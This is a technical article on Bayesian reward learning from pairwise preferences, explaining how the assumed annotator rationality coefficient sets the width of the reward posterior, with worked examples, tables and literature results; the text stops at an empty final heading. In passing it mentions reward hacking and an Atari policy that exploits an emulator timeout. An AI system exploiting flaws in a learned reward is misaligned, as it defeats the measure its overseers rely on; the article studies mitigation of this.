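# How assumptions about annotator noise set the width of a reward posterior

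## What does an exact sampler guarantee about a reward posterior?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an AI system might do, such as a robot's path, a stretch of play in a video game or an answer to a question. Training pushes the system towards behaviour with high numbers. Few people can write down a reward function for what they care about, so researchers often infer one from choices. An annotator picks the better of two options, and researchers fit a statistical model to find rewards that would explain the annotator's choices. For language models, this is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most reward models produce one best-fitting function. A Bayesian reward model produces a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, and its users interpret the spread of that distribution as uncertainty about what people want.

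That reading can go wrong even when the computation is flawless, because the spread depends on an assumption about how often annotators make mistakes.

### From choices to a posterior

People do not always pick the option they value more. They misread, they get tired, or the two options are nearly equal. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write Δ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. Then

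P(the annotator prefers A) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The rationality coefficient β models how rational the annotator is. At β = 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either option, whatever the rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that as β grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out any reward function ranking the rejected option higher. They also derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for a result that is, on average, within some margin ε of the best one. A larger margin means a smaller β. The derivation gives a reason for the curve's shape, but someone still has to supply the value of β.

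The modeller computes the posterior with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which is a distribution over reward functions before any labels arrive, multiply it by the likelihood of each observed label, and rescale the product so that it sums to one.

Suppose ten annotators independently compare the same two options, and seven prefer A. With β = 1 and a flat prior over Δ, the posterior is proportional to σ(Δ)⁷σ(−Δ)³. It peaks at Δ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, where the predicted share of votes for A equals the observed 70%. Its standard deviation is 0.74, and its 95% credible interval, the range that holds the middle 95% of the posterior probability, runs from −0.41 to 2.51. The interval includes negative values, so B could still be the better option. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the standard deviation falls to 0.22 and the interval shrinks to roughly 0.4 to 1.3.

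Even as votes accumulate, the next annotator still has about a 30% chance of picking B. This is noise in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty), as opposed to uncertainty about the reward (epistemic uncertainty). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models from ETH Zurich, separates the two with a standard identity: the variance of the next label equals the variance of the predicted probability p across the posterior, plus the average Bernoulli variance p(1 − p) that would remain if the reward were known. In the example, the total is 0.21 after both ten and a hundred votes, but the part due to uncertainty about the reward falls from 0.019 to 0.002.

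The modeller decides how to separate annotator noise from uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* treats the label as random given the reward and adds no noise to the reward. It also describes models that add Gaussian noise to the reward, which flattens the curve σ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable for the ambiguity in people's preferences and a separate distribution over the model's last-layer weights for what the model has not yet learned. Given the same votes, these likelihoods may attribute different amounts of the disagreement to noise.

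### The curvature rule

For large samples there is a shortcut to the width. The log-likelihood of the ten votes is 7 ln σ(Δ) + 3 ln σ(−Δ). Near its peak this curve looks like an upside-down parabola, and the exponential of such a parabola is a normal distribution whose variance is one over the parabola's curvature. Hence the rule:

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak),

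where curvature means the size of the second derivative. At β = 1 each vote contributes σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the peak. Ten votes give a curvature of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.69, a little below the exact 0.74. A hundred votes give 0.218 against an exact 0.220. With several unknown weights, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives takes the place of the one-over.

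The rule requires a likelihood with a peak and enough data to make the prior unimportant. If all ten annotators prefer A, the likelihood keeps rising as Δ grows and has no peak, so the prior determines how far the posterior extends.

### What the sampler delivers

A modeller can tabulate the posterior on a grid when there is one unknown, but not when there are dozens. The standard tool then is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm. From the current weights w, it proposes nearby weights w′ and divides the posterior density at w′ by the density at w. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, moves to w′ if the number is below that ratio, and otherwise stays at w and records w again. The rescaling constant in Bayes' rule, which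 usually can't be computed, cancels in the ratio.

Suppose the proposals are symmetric, so the sampler is as likely to propose w′ from w as w from w′. If the chain has the target distribution π, the probability that it is at w and then moves to w′ is proportional to π(w) · min(1, π(w′)/π(w)), which equals the smaller of π(w) and π(w′). This expression is the same when w and w′ are swapped, so moves in the two directions are equally likely. *Regeneration and Fixed-Width Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2009) calls this reversibility and proves that it makes π stationary, meaning that a chain with distribution π at one step has it at every later step.

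To converge to π when started elsewhere, the chain must also be irreducible, meaning roughly that it can reach every region that matters, and aperiodic, meaning that it does not cycle through regions in a fixed order. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) states that under these conditions the distribution of the nth sample converges to π from almost every starting point. A somewhat stronger condition, positive Harris recurrence, guarantees convergence from every starting point. Unlike the curvature rule, the sampler does not need the target to resemble a normal distribution, so the target may be lopsided or have several peaks.

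An "exact" sampler is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run, so any finite run gives an approximation. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) surveys proved results on the speed of convergence. Practitioners discard the early part of the run and inspect plots for signs that the chain is stuck.

None of these conditions involves the annotators. The target π is the product of the prior and likelihood that the modeller specified, and the theorem holds whether or not that likelihood is a good one. Rerunning the ten-vote example with β = 2 instead of β = 1 gives a posterior half as wide, because with a flat prior the width is proportional to 1/β. The chain converges just as reliably, and both runs would pass every convergence check, but at most one of them can describe how the ten people chose.

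### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, brought this kind of sampling to high-dimensional problems. Earlier Bayesian methods learned rewards from demonstrations and had to work out optimal behaviour from scratch for each candidate reward function, which took more than ten hours per sample on Atari video games. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) replaced the demonstration likelihood with a Bradley–Terry likelihood over pairs of ranked demonstrations. They trained a neural network to turn game screens into 64 features, froze it, and made the reward a weighted sum of those features, so only the weights of this linear last layer remained uncertain. Each demonstration's features need to be summed only once, so testing a new set of weights takes a handful of multiplications,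 and a laptop produced 100,000 samples from 66 preference labels in about five minutes.

For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran the Metropolis algorithm for 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every 20th sample after that, which leaves about 9,750 draws. They write that β "models the confidence in the preference labels". They set it to 1 for Atari and rescaled every proposed weight vector to length one (‖w‖₂ = 1). In a set of small gridworlds they used β = 50. They give no reason for either value. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version, doesn't specify a value for β. It also makes the absolute values of the weights sum to one instead, which changes the size of the reward differences that β multiplies.

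Setting the coefficient β to 1 was a strong assumption about annotators here, because rewards add up over thousands of frames. In the game Beam Rider, the posterior mean return was 17.1 for the weakest of four test policies and 22.7 for the next. At β = 1, a gap of 5.6 between two trajectories implies that a judge prefers the better one 99.6% of the time, or makes about one mistake in 270. The rankings actually contained no mistakes, since they came from the true game scores. The likelihood also treats all 66 pairs of the twelve demonstrations as independent evidence, although 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. It is hard to say how much this double counting narrowed the posterior, because pairs that lie far apart add little curvature.

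The sampler seems to have worked. Brown and Niekum plotted three randomly chosen weights over the run and judged that they mixed rapidly. Such a plot can reveal that a chain has failed to reach its target distribution, but it provides no evidence about β.

### What people do with the width

Brown and colleagues used the posterior to compute safety bounds. They calculated a policy's expected return under every sampled reward function and took the 5th percentile as a lower bound. In Beam Rider, this helped them detect a policy that does nothing and survives until the emulator times out. Its mean return under the posterior was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best test policy, but its lower bound was −1,557. The bound was less helpful in Breakout, where a policy with a true average score of 401 received a bound of −370, while a policy that never releases the ball, and scores zero, received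 1.0. They corrected this by ranking one run of each policy against the original demonstrations and sampling again. In Seaquest, the do-nothing policy had both a high mean and a high lower bound until they added another ranked demonstration.

These experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly. They cannot show whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time, because the learned returns and the game scores have no common unit. Brown and colleagues write that the bounds are "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make", which they list as good features, rapid mixing of the chain and accurate preferences. The sampler's guarantee concerns only the mixing assumption.

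A second use is choosing the next question. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, pick the comparison whose answer should carry the most information about the reward. If every sampled reward function predicts a 50–50 split on some pair, the answer is pure noise. If half the samples predict 90% for A and the other half 10%, the average prediction is again 50–50, but the answer gives about 0.53 bits of information about the reward. The method therefore depends on separating label noise from uncertainty about the reward. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) applies the same general idea to comparative judgement in education. It uses a Gibbs sampler, a relative of the Metropolis algorithm that redraws one block of unknowns at a time.

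The third use is to make optimisation more cautious. A system that optimises hard against a learned reward tends to find places where the reward is wrong, and *RewardUQ* lists several methods that penalise or filter out answers whose reward is uncertain. A posterior that is too narrow weakens that protection, and one that is too wide makes the system too cautious.

*RewardUQ* writes the preference probability as σ of the plain reward difference, which amounts to β = 1 in the units of the network's output. (The paper uses the symbol β for the number of standard deviations in an interval, which is 2 for some methods and 0.5 for another.) One of its models gets its width from the curvature rule. Each comparison should enter the curvature with the weight σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which never exceeds a quarter, but the implementation gives every comparison a weight of one to save computation. Where the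 labels outweigh the prior, this multiplies the curvature by at least four and cuts the standard deviation to half or less of what the stated likelihood implies. The paper's calibration score for bounds penalises only bounds that the observed frequencies cross, so it would detect an interval that is too narrow but not one that is too wide.

Zhou and Biyik keep β explicit and generate artificial labels with β = 7, which makes about 5–15% of them wrong. Their filter updates a normal approximation to the posterior after each answer. It replaces the Bernoulli noise of a label with Gaussian noise of constant variance 0.07, whereas the Bernoulli variance for an evenly matched pair is 0.25. They chose 0.07 by trial and report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. The model overfitted after a few questions when they assumed too little label noise and a broad prior, and it barely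 learned when they assumed too much label noise and a narrow prior.

Their comparison also includes a Markov chain sampler over the last layer. The sampler took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for the filter, and predicted held-out preferences about equally well. When the labels came from a crowd of real annotators with differing preferences, none of the methods, including the sampler, predicted the labels well.

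## How does the assumed rationality set the width?

The seven-to-three vote has an exact posterior for every value of β, so it needs no sampler. With a flat prior, the density of Δ is proportional to σ(βΔ)⁷σ(−βΔ)³. Now switch from Δ to the choice probability p = σ(βΔ). Because dp/dΔ = βp(1 − p), the change of variable divides the density by βp(1 − p), which leaves p⁶(1 − p)² up to a constant. That is the Beta(7, 3) distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, and β has dropped out of it. The votes alone determine what the modeller believes about p. The coefficient matters only on the way back from p to a reward difference:

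Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β.

Under Beta(7, 3), the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) have a mean of 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.74. So Δ has mean 0.95/β and standard deviation 0.74/β. (The mean lies a little above the peak, at 0.85/β, because the posterior has a longer tail on the right.)

| β | Mean of Δ | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval | Probability that A is better |
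|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.48 | −0.81 to 5.03 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | −0.41 to 2.51 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.50 | 91% |

Raising β from 0.5 to 5 makes the posterior ten times narrower on the same ten votes. The mean shrinks by the same factor, so the relative width is 0.78 in every row, and the probability that A is better doesn't change. The narrowing may therefore be only a change in the unit of reward, but it matters to anyone who uses the width in absolute terms. For example, if a modeller keeps asking for votes until the standard deviation falls below 0.2, and the share for A stays at 70%, they need about 120 votes at β = 1, while at β = 5 the first ten are enough.

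The exact 1/β scaling depends on the flat prior. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the curvature rule gives widths of about 0.79, 0.55 and 0.14 for the three values of β. At the smallest β, the prior mostly determines the width, and as β goes to zero the posterior returns to the prior.

### One vote each way

Suppose only two annotators vote, and they disagree. The posterior is proportional to σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ), and the same change of variable makes p uniform between 0 and 1. Δ then follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is π/(β√3), or 1.81/β. The 95% interval is ±3.66 at β = 1 and ±0.73 at β = 5. At β = 50, which Brown and colleagues used in their gridworlds, it is ±0.07.

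A split vote narrows the posterior when it would be unlikely if one option were clearly better. Two annotators split with probability 2σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ), which is 50% when the options are equal. If Δ = 1, the probability is 39% at β = 1, so a split is only weak evidence that the options are equal. At β = 5 the probability is only 1.3%, and a split favours Δ = 0 over Δ = 1 by about 38 to one. Assuming a high β therefore concentrates the posterior around "equally good", even when the only evidence for this is that two people disagreed.

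If the two annotators agree, the likelihood has no peak for any β, as with ten unanimous votes, because in this model only a dissenting vote puts an upper limit on Δ.

Votes can also split when the options differ in value but the difference is hidden, as when an answer is fluent but subtly misleading. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes these comparisons from those that are hard because the options are close in value. In its model, β measures the annotator's attention and varies between comparisons. When attention is low, votes split nearly 50–50 even if Δ is large. A model with a single high β can't account for hidden differences, so its estimate of Δ is near zero with a narrow interval in both cases.

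### The information in one comparison

The curvature rule extends the argument to any pair. A vote for A adds ln σ(βΔ) to the log-likelihood, which has slope β(1 − p) and second derivative −β²p(1 − p). A vote for B adds ln σ(−βΔ), which has slope −βp and the same second derivative. So whichever way the vote goes, it increases the curvature by

I = β²p(1 − p), where p = σ(βΔ).

Statisticians call this the Fisher information of the comparison. After n votes the standard deviation is about 1/√(nI).

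At small β the annotator chooses almost at random, so p(1 − p) is about a quarter and I is about β²/4. Halving β then quadruples the number of labels needed for a given width. Xing derives the same scaling for the most basic question about a pair, showing that telling Δ = δ from Δ = −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels.

Raising β helps at first, because a given change in Δ then moves the choice probability further. It also pushes p towards 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks. For large βΔ it shrinks like e^(−βΔ), much faster than β² grows. Setting the derivative of I with respect to β to zero gives

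βΔ · tanh(βΔ/2) = 2,

whose solution is βΔ ≈ 2.40. At that point the annotator picks the better option 92% of the time. The table takes a true difference of Δ = 1 and asks how many votes would bring the standard deviation down to 0.1.

| β | Chance of picking the better option | Information per vote | Votes for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
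| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

The last entry is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because at β = 10 we expect just one mistake in 22,000 votes, and the posterior is far from normal when one vote carries so much of the evidence about the size of Δ. The peak also limits how precisely votes on one pair can determine Δ. Even if annotators make mistakes at the most informative rate, the relative width is about 1.5/√n, so a relative width of 10% takes about 230 votes.

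A modeller learns little from an annotator's choice that they could have predicted. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) studies which response pairs to send to annotators when training a language model's reward model. It compares a predictable choice to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result shows little about how good either player is.

This result differs from the first table, where the width kept falling as 1/β, because the two calculations hold different things fixed. The first kept the votes at seven to three and changed the coefficient in the model, so p stayed near 0.7 and I grew as β². The second keeps the true difference fixed and lets the annotators become more reliable, so the votes change. A modeller who enters a larger β gets the narrower posterior of the first calculation even if the annotators are no more reliable than before.

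In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) apply the rise and fall of I to a simulated learner that knows each teacher's β and chooses which teacher to ask. Suppose A is slightly better than B. A perfectly rational teacher always picks A, which shows that A is better but not by how much, while a teacher who sometimes picks B provides evidence that the gap is small. For a normally distributed belief about the reward, they found that a high β is most informative when the belief is broad or centred on zero, and a lower β when it is narrow and centred away from zero.

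A toy restaurant recommender experiment used three unknown weights and 21 simulated teachers, whose rationality coefficients (β) were known and ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the most informative β fell as the belief about the weights narrowed. Choosing teachers by expected error beat always asking the most rational one. Because the teachers were simulated and their coefficients known, the experiment supports the mathematics but gives little evidence about whether anyone could deliberately find a suitably unreliable human annotator.

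### Many comparisons and many weights

Researchers usually collect one or a few votes on each of many pairs, rather than hundreds on one pair. From these votes they estimate a vector of weights w, where a pair with feature difference x has reward difference w·x. Each comparison then adds β²p(1 − p) times the matrix xxᵀ to the curvature. Shen and colleagues give this sum for β = 1. A comparison is most useful when the two options differ a lot in their features but have nearly the same reward, because x is then large and p is close to a half.

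*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2024) shows how the width depends on β when the pairs vary, in a simple case. The weight vector w has d entries and length one, and each entry of x is an independent standard normal variable, so a typical reward difference has size 1. The paper finds three regimes for the number of comparisons needed to estimate w to within a distance ε.

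| Range of β | Comparisons needed for error ε | Width after n comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 | d/(β²ε²) | √(d/n)/β |
| From about 1 to about 1/ε | d/(βε²) | √(d/(βn)) |
| Above about 1/ε | d/ε | d/n |

The middle column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Hsu and Mazumdar proved lower bounds that apply to every estimator and nearly matched them with a different estimator in each regime. The low-β estimator averages the feature differences, each multiplied by the sign of its label. The middle-regime estimator penalises each wrong prediction by how far wrong it is, and the high-β estimator only counts the wrong predictions.

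Their theorems about estimators also apply to posteriors when the true weights come from the prior and the annotators choose with the β in the model. In that case, the posterior variance, averaged over datasets, equals the mean squared error of the posterior mean, and no estimator has a smaller mean squared error. Solving the middle column for ε therefore gives the right-hand column, up to the same factors. In terms of n, the boundary between the last two rows lies near β = n/d. The typical reward difference has size 1, so the width in this table is also the width relative to the reward difference for a typical new pair.

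The change at β ≈ 1 comes from the supply of near-equal pairs. Below it, almost every pair has an uncertain outcome, and the information per comparison is about β²/4, as before. Above it, most answers are predictable. An outcome is uncertain only if |w·x| is below roughly 1/β, and for normally distributed differences the share of such pairs is proportional to 1/β. Hsu and Mazumdar prove that the average of p(1 − p) falls at this rate; for large β it is close to 0.4/β. Multiplying by β² gives about 0.4β of information per comparison. Information doesn't collapse exponentially, as it does for a single pair, because some pairs are always near indifference and these become more informative as β rises.

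With two weights, the widths are easy to calculate because a unit-length vector in the plane is described by one angle. The next table gives the posterior standard deviation of that angle, in radians, after 1,000 random comparisons, calculated with the curvature rule. "In doubt" means the choice probability lies between 8% and 92%.

| β | Share of pairs in doubt | Information per comparison | Width |
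|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.059 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.207 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.88 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 4% | 19.9 | 0.007 |

Doubling the assumed rationality β from 0.5 to 1 nearly halves the width of the reward posterior. Raising β tenfold, from 5 to 50, divides the width by only 3.3, close to the square root of ten. At β = 50, about 38 of the 1,000 comparisons supply most of the information.

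Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain the role of near-equal pairs in the same way. When the reward difference is large, the true weights and any weights close to them all predict the same label with near certainty, so the label can't be used to tell them apart. They also proved that ordinary maximum likelihood reaches the best possible rate for the direction of the weights, a question Hsu and Mazumdar had left open.

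They do not fix the length of the weight vector, so that length, which they call the "signal strength" B, plays the role of β. If n is well below Bd, some set of weights very probably fits every label perfectly, and the likelihood then has no peak. The same thing happens with a single weight when ten annotators all prefer A. Up to constants, the peak disappears at β ≈ n/d, where Hsu and Mazumdar's last regime begins, so the curvature rule fails there and the width stops following √(d/(βn)).

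All of this depends on having pairs with nearly equal rewards. Chardon and colleagues show that the normal distribution is a favourable case, and that for features taking only the values +1 and −1, the outcome depends heavily on the direction of the weights. If all the weight sits on one such feature, every reward difference has the same size, so no pair is close and the information per comparison again falls off like β²e^(−β). A dataset of easy comparisons can therefore leave a wide posterior even when the annotators almost never make a mistake.

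When the length of the weights is not fixed in advance, more reliable annotators make the direction of the weights easier to learn but their length harder to learn. The direction captures which features matter relative to each other, and the length captures how strongly people feel about them overall. R denotes the length, with β absorbed into it. The informative pairs are those whose feature difference has a component of only about 1/R along the weights. Lengthening the weights by a small amount h shifts the log-odds of such a pair by about h/R. Squaring the shift per unit of h and multiplying by the share of informative pairs, 1/R, gives information of order 1/R³. The error in the length is therefore about √(R³/n), and *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (Chen and Mazumdar, 2026) proves that no estimator can improve on that rate. The error in the direction is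 √(d/(nR)), which shrinks as R grows.

### The limit of infinite β

As β grows without limit, σ(βΔ) approaches 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if Δ is negative, so each label becomes a hard constraint. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the reward functions that satisfy all the labels, and rescaled.

For linear rewards, each comparison cuts the space of weights in half along a flat boundary. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can walk across a rug or around it. If a person prefers the path around the rug, that choice rules out the half of the space in which walking on the rug is good. It gives no evidence about the value of reaching the goal, since both paths end there. Jeon and colleagues note that most earlier methods for recovering rewards from comparisons used constraints of this kind, with various penalties for violations.

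If annotators cannot err, only the first vote on a pair narrows the posterior, and repeating the comparison adds no information. For example, a uniform prior on Δ from −1 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58. One vote for A leaves a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and a hundred more votes for A don't change it.

When β is infinite, new pairs narrow the posterior quickly. In the two-weight example, each comparison draws a line through the centre of the circle at a random angle and removes the half on the wrong side. The remaining arc extends from the true direction to the nearest cut on each side. After n comparisons, each of those two cuts is on average π/(n + 1) away, so the arc's average length is 2π/(n + 1). With a flat prior, the posterior is uniform on that arc, and its standard deviation averages 0.0018 after 1,000 comparisons, compared with 0.007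 at β = 50. The standard deviation falls as 1/n, whereas at any fixed finite β it eventually falls as 1/√n.

The same geometry explains the d/n in Hsu and Mazumdar's last regime. Two weight vectors a small distance ε apart rank the options differently in a fraction ε/π of random pairs, so it takes about π/ε comparisons to find one that distinguishes them. Annotators make mistakes in at most about 0.8/β of comparisons. Once β exceeds about 2.5/ε, mistakes are no more common than pairs that distinguish the two vectors, and making the annotators more reliable helps little.

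The hard-constraint posterior exists only if the reward functions that satisfy every label have positive prior probability. If one annotator picks A and another picks B, only reward functions with Δ exactly zero remain. A continuous prior gives that set zero probability, so the posterior is undefined. At large finite β, the posterior for one vote each way exists and has width 1.81/β, which shrinks to a spike at Δ = 0 as β grows. A sampler run at β = 50 or 500 will therefore return a very narrow distribution when labels conflict, whereas the hard-constraint calculation would fail and reveal the conflict.

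## Can rationality be told apart from the scale of the rewards?

Preference labels alone can't separate an annotator's rationality from the scale of the rewards. An annotator votes for A over B with probability σ(βΔ), where β is the rationality coefficient and Δ is A's reward minus B's, so the likelihood depends only on the product of β and Δ. An annotator with β = 2 facing a difference of 0.5 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does an annotator with β = 1 facing a difference of 1. If we double every reward and halve β, every label keeps the same probability. More votes give a more precise estimate of the product, but they don't help to split it into its factors.

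*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) describes an annotator who perceives each answer's reward multiplied by a rationality factor β, plus random noise of fixed size, and picks the answer that seems better. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the Bradley–Terry likelihood follows exactly. So βΔ is the reward difference Δ measured against the annotator's noise, and a modeller who sets β = 1 makes that noise the unit of reward. If a more careful group then labels the same answers, the fitted reward differences grow.

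Letting the noise vary between answers doesn't separate rationality from the scale of the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer its own mean reward and noise level. It proves that multiplying all the means and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged.

### What the prior adds

A prior can separate rationality from the scale of the rewards, because the modeller states the prior in units of reward. Suppose the prior on Δ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let z = βΔ be the log-odds of a vote for A. Then z has a normal prior with standard deviation βs, and the likelihood of the votes depends only on z. The posterior for z therefore depends on β and s only through βs. Raising β from 1 to 10 has the same effect as raising s from 1 to 10 and then dividing every reward by ten.

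The curvature rule, with the prior's own curvature of 1/s² included, gives

posterior standard deviation of Δ ≈ s / √(1 + n·p(1 − p)·(βs)²),

where n is the number of votes and p is the choice probability at the peak of the posterior. The 1 under the root comes from the prior and the other term from the votes. For the seven-to-three vote and a standard normal prior (s = 1), the results are as follows.

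| β | Peak of Δ | Width | Relative width | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 5.1 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.0085 | 0.007 | 0.81 | 89% |

From β = 10 onwards, the prior hardly matters. Raising β by another factor of ten divides the peak and the width by ten and leaves the last two columns unchanged. The small differences from the exact flat-prior values, 0.78 and 91%, come from the normal approximation. At β = 0.1, the prior puts the log-odds within about 0.1 of zero, so nearly every pair is close to a coin toss and, under the model, a seven-to-three vote is mostly luck. The width stays near its prior value of 1, and the probability that A is better falls to 58%, which no change of unit could produce.

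The prior and the votes have equal influence when n·p(1 − p)·(βs)² = 1. For close pairs, this happens near βs = 2/√n, which is about 0.6 after ten votes and 0.06 after a thousand. For a model with d unknown weights and one vote on each of n varied pairs, the same calculation gives equal influence near βs = 2√(d/n), where s is now the prior standard deviation of a typical reward difference. If the model has as many weights as labels, this threshold is about 2, so at β = 1 and s = 1 the prior still has more influence than the votes.

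The rationality parameter β sets only the units of the rewards when nothing else fixes their scale, the labels outweigh the prior, and the user needs only rankings or relative posterior widths. It affects the answer itself when labels are few, the prior is informative, or the modeller fixes the length of the weight vector.

Bayesian REX, for example, fixes the length of its weight vector at one. The rewards then can't scale up or down to compensate for a different β, so setting β = 1 is an assumption about how often people err. The workshop version instead requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to one, which lets a vector of 64 weights have any length between 1/8 and 1. Setting β = 1 there is equivalent to setting β between 1/8 and 1 in the later version, depending on how many features matter.

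Money can also fix the scale. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a planner who learns households' costs of shifting their electricity use from pairwise choices. They assume that each household's β is known and set it to 1 "without loss of generality". This is valid if the planner also rescales the assumed upper bound on the cost parameters and converts the estimates back before adding them up. But an unnoticed error in β would matter, because the planner adds costs across households and bases payments on them. A household whose β is twice the assumed value would appear to have costs twice as high.

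### Unanimous votes

If all ten annotators prefer A, the likelihood has no peak and the area beneath it is infinite. Under a flat prior, the posterior is then improper, meaning that no rescaling can make it a probability distribution. A normal prior fixes this but also sets the posterior's width. At β = 1, prior standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100 give posterior widths of 0.66, 5.6 and 60. For the seven-to-three vote, the width stops growing at 0.74 as the prior widens.

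The next table holds the prior at a standard deviation of 1 and varies β instead.

| β | Width after 7 of 10 | Width after 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.60 |

At high β the votes become hard constraints, so if the annotators all agree, votes after the first add no information. The posterior is then the positive half of the prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.60. Raising β therefore narrows the posterior when annotators disagree, but not when they all agree.

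With several weights, unanimity takes the form of separation, meaning that some weight vector ranks every pair the way the labels do. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) analyzes separation under a Cauchy prior, a bell curve with very heavy tails that statisticians had recommended as a default for such data. The posterior is proper, but a weight has no posterior mean if its feature separates the data by itself. Ten unanimous votes on one pair meet that condition, so the posterior for Δ has no mean and no finite standard deviation, although its credible intervals still exist. A sampler would still return a standard deviation, but the value would not settle as the run got longer. Ghosh and colleagues found that normal priors gave more reasonable scales under separation and predicted about as well.

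A single vote is the smallest unanimous dataset, and a common one. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three options with rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. That single vote has a 27% chance of going to the third option, in which case the best-fitting reward model places the third option infinitely far above the first. A Bayesian model with a standard normal prior on the reward difference and β = 1 would move its mean by only 0.41 and narrow its width from 1 to 0.91. This width correctly reflects how little data there is on the pair, but it comes almost entirely from the prior.

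### What β = 1 means for a neural network

Reward models for language models come close to the unanimous case. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the items in this setting are typically unique pairs of a prompt and a response, so most comparisons never recur and annotators have no chance to disagree about them. A large enough network can then satisfy every label. If it gives each preferred answer a reward 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss per pair, ln(1 + e^(−2)), is 0.127. Doubling all the outputs reduces the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again reduces it further. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that this happens because training treats the preferred answer as the winner with probability 1, which only an infinite reward difference can reach.

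In practice, common training choices limit the growth. Zhu and colleagues note that developers usually train a reward model for a single pass through the data, because its loss on fresh data can rise after that. Penalties on large weights have a similar effect. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a prior and shows that it keeps the optimum finite. All of these methods limit the growth as the prior does in the ten-vote example, whether or not anyone chose them with the scale of rewards in mind.

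The standard loss contains no rationality coefficient β. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss from the unscaled difference between two scores, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that the scores are unbounded. If a network's output can take any scale, leaving out β implies nothing about annotators, because setting β = 2 in the loss would lead the network to halve its outputs and make the same predictions.

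The default matters once another quantity is fixed in the same units. A weight penalty of fixed strength or a prior on the last layer has this effect, since both limit the scale and bring back the dependence on βs. The next stage of training also introduces such a quantity. In the setting that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(λr), where r is the learned reward and λ controls how far the policy may move. Halving all the rewards leaves this policy unchanged if the developer also doubles λ. The policy does change if the developer halves the rewards but keeps the same λ, or keeps a rule such as "subtract half a unit for uncertainty".

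### Learning β once the scale is fixed

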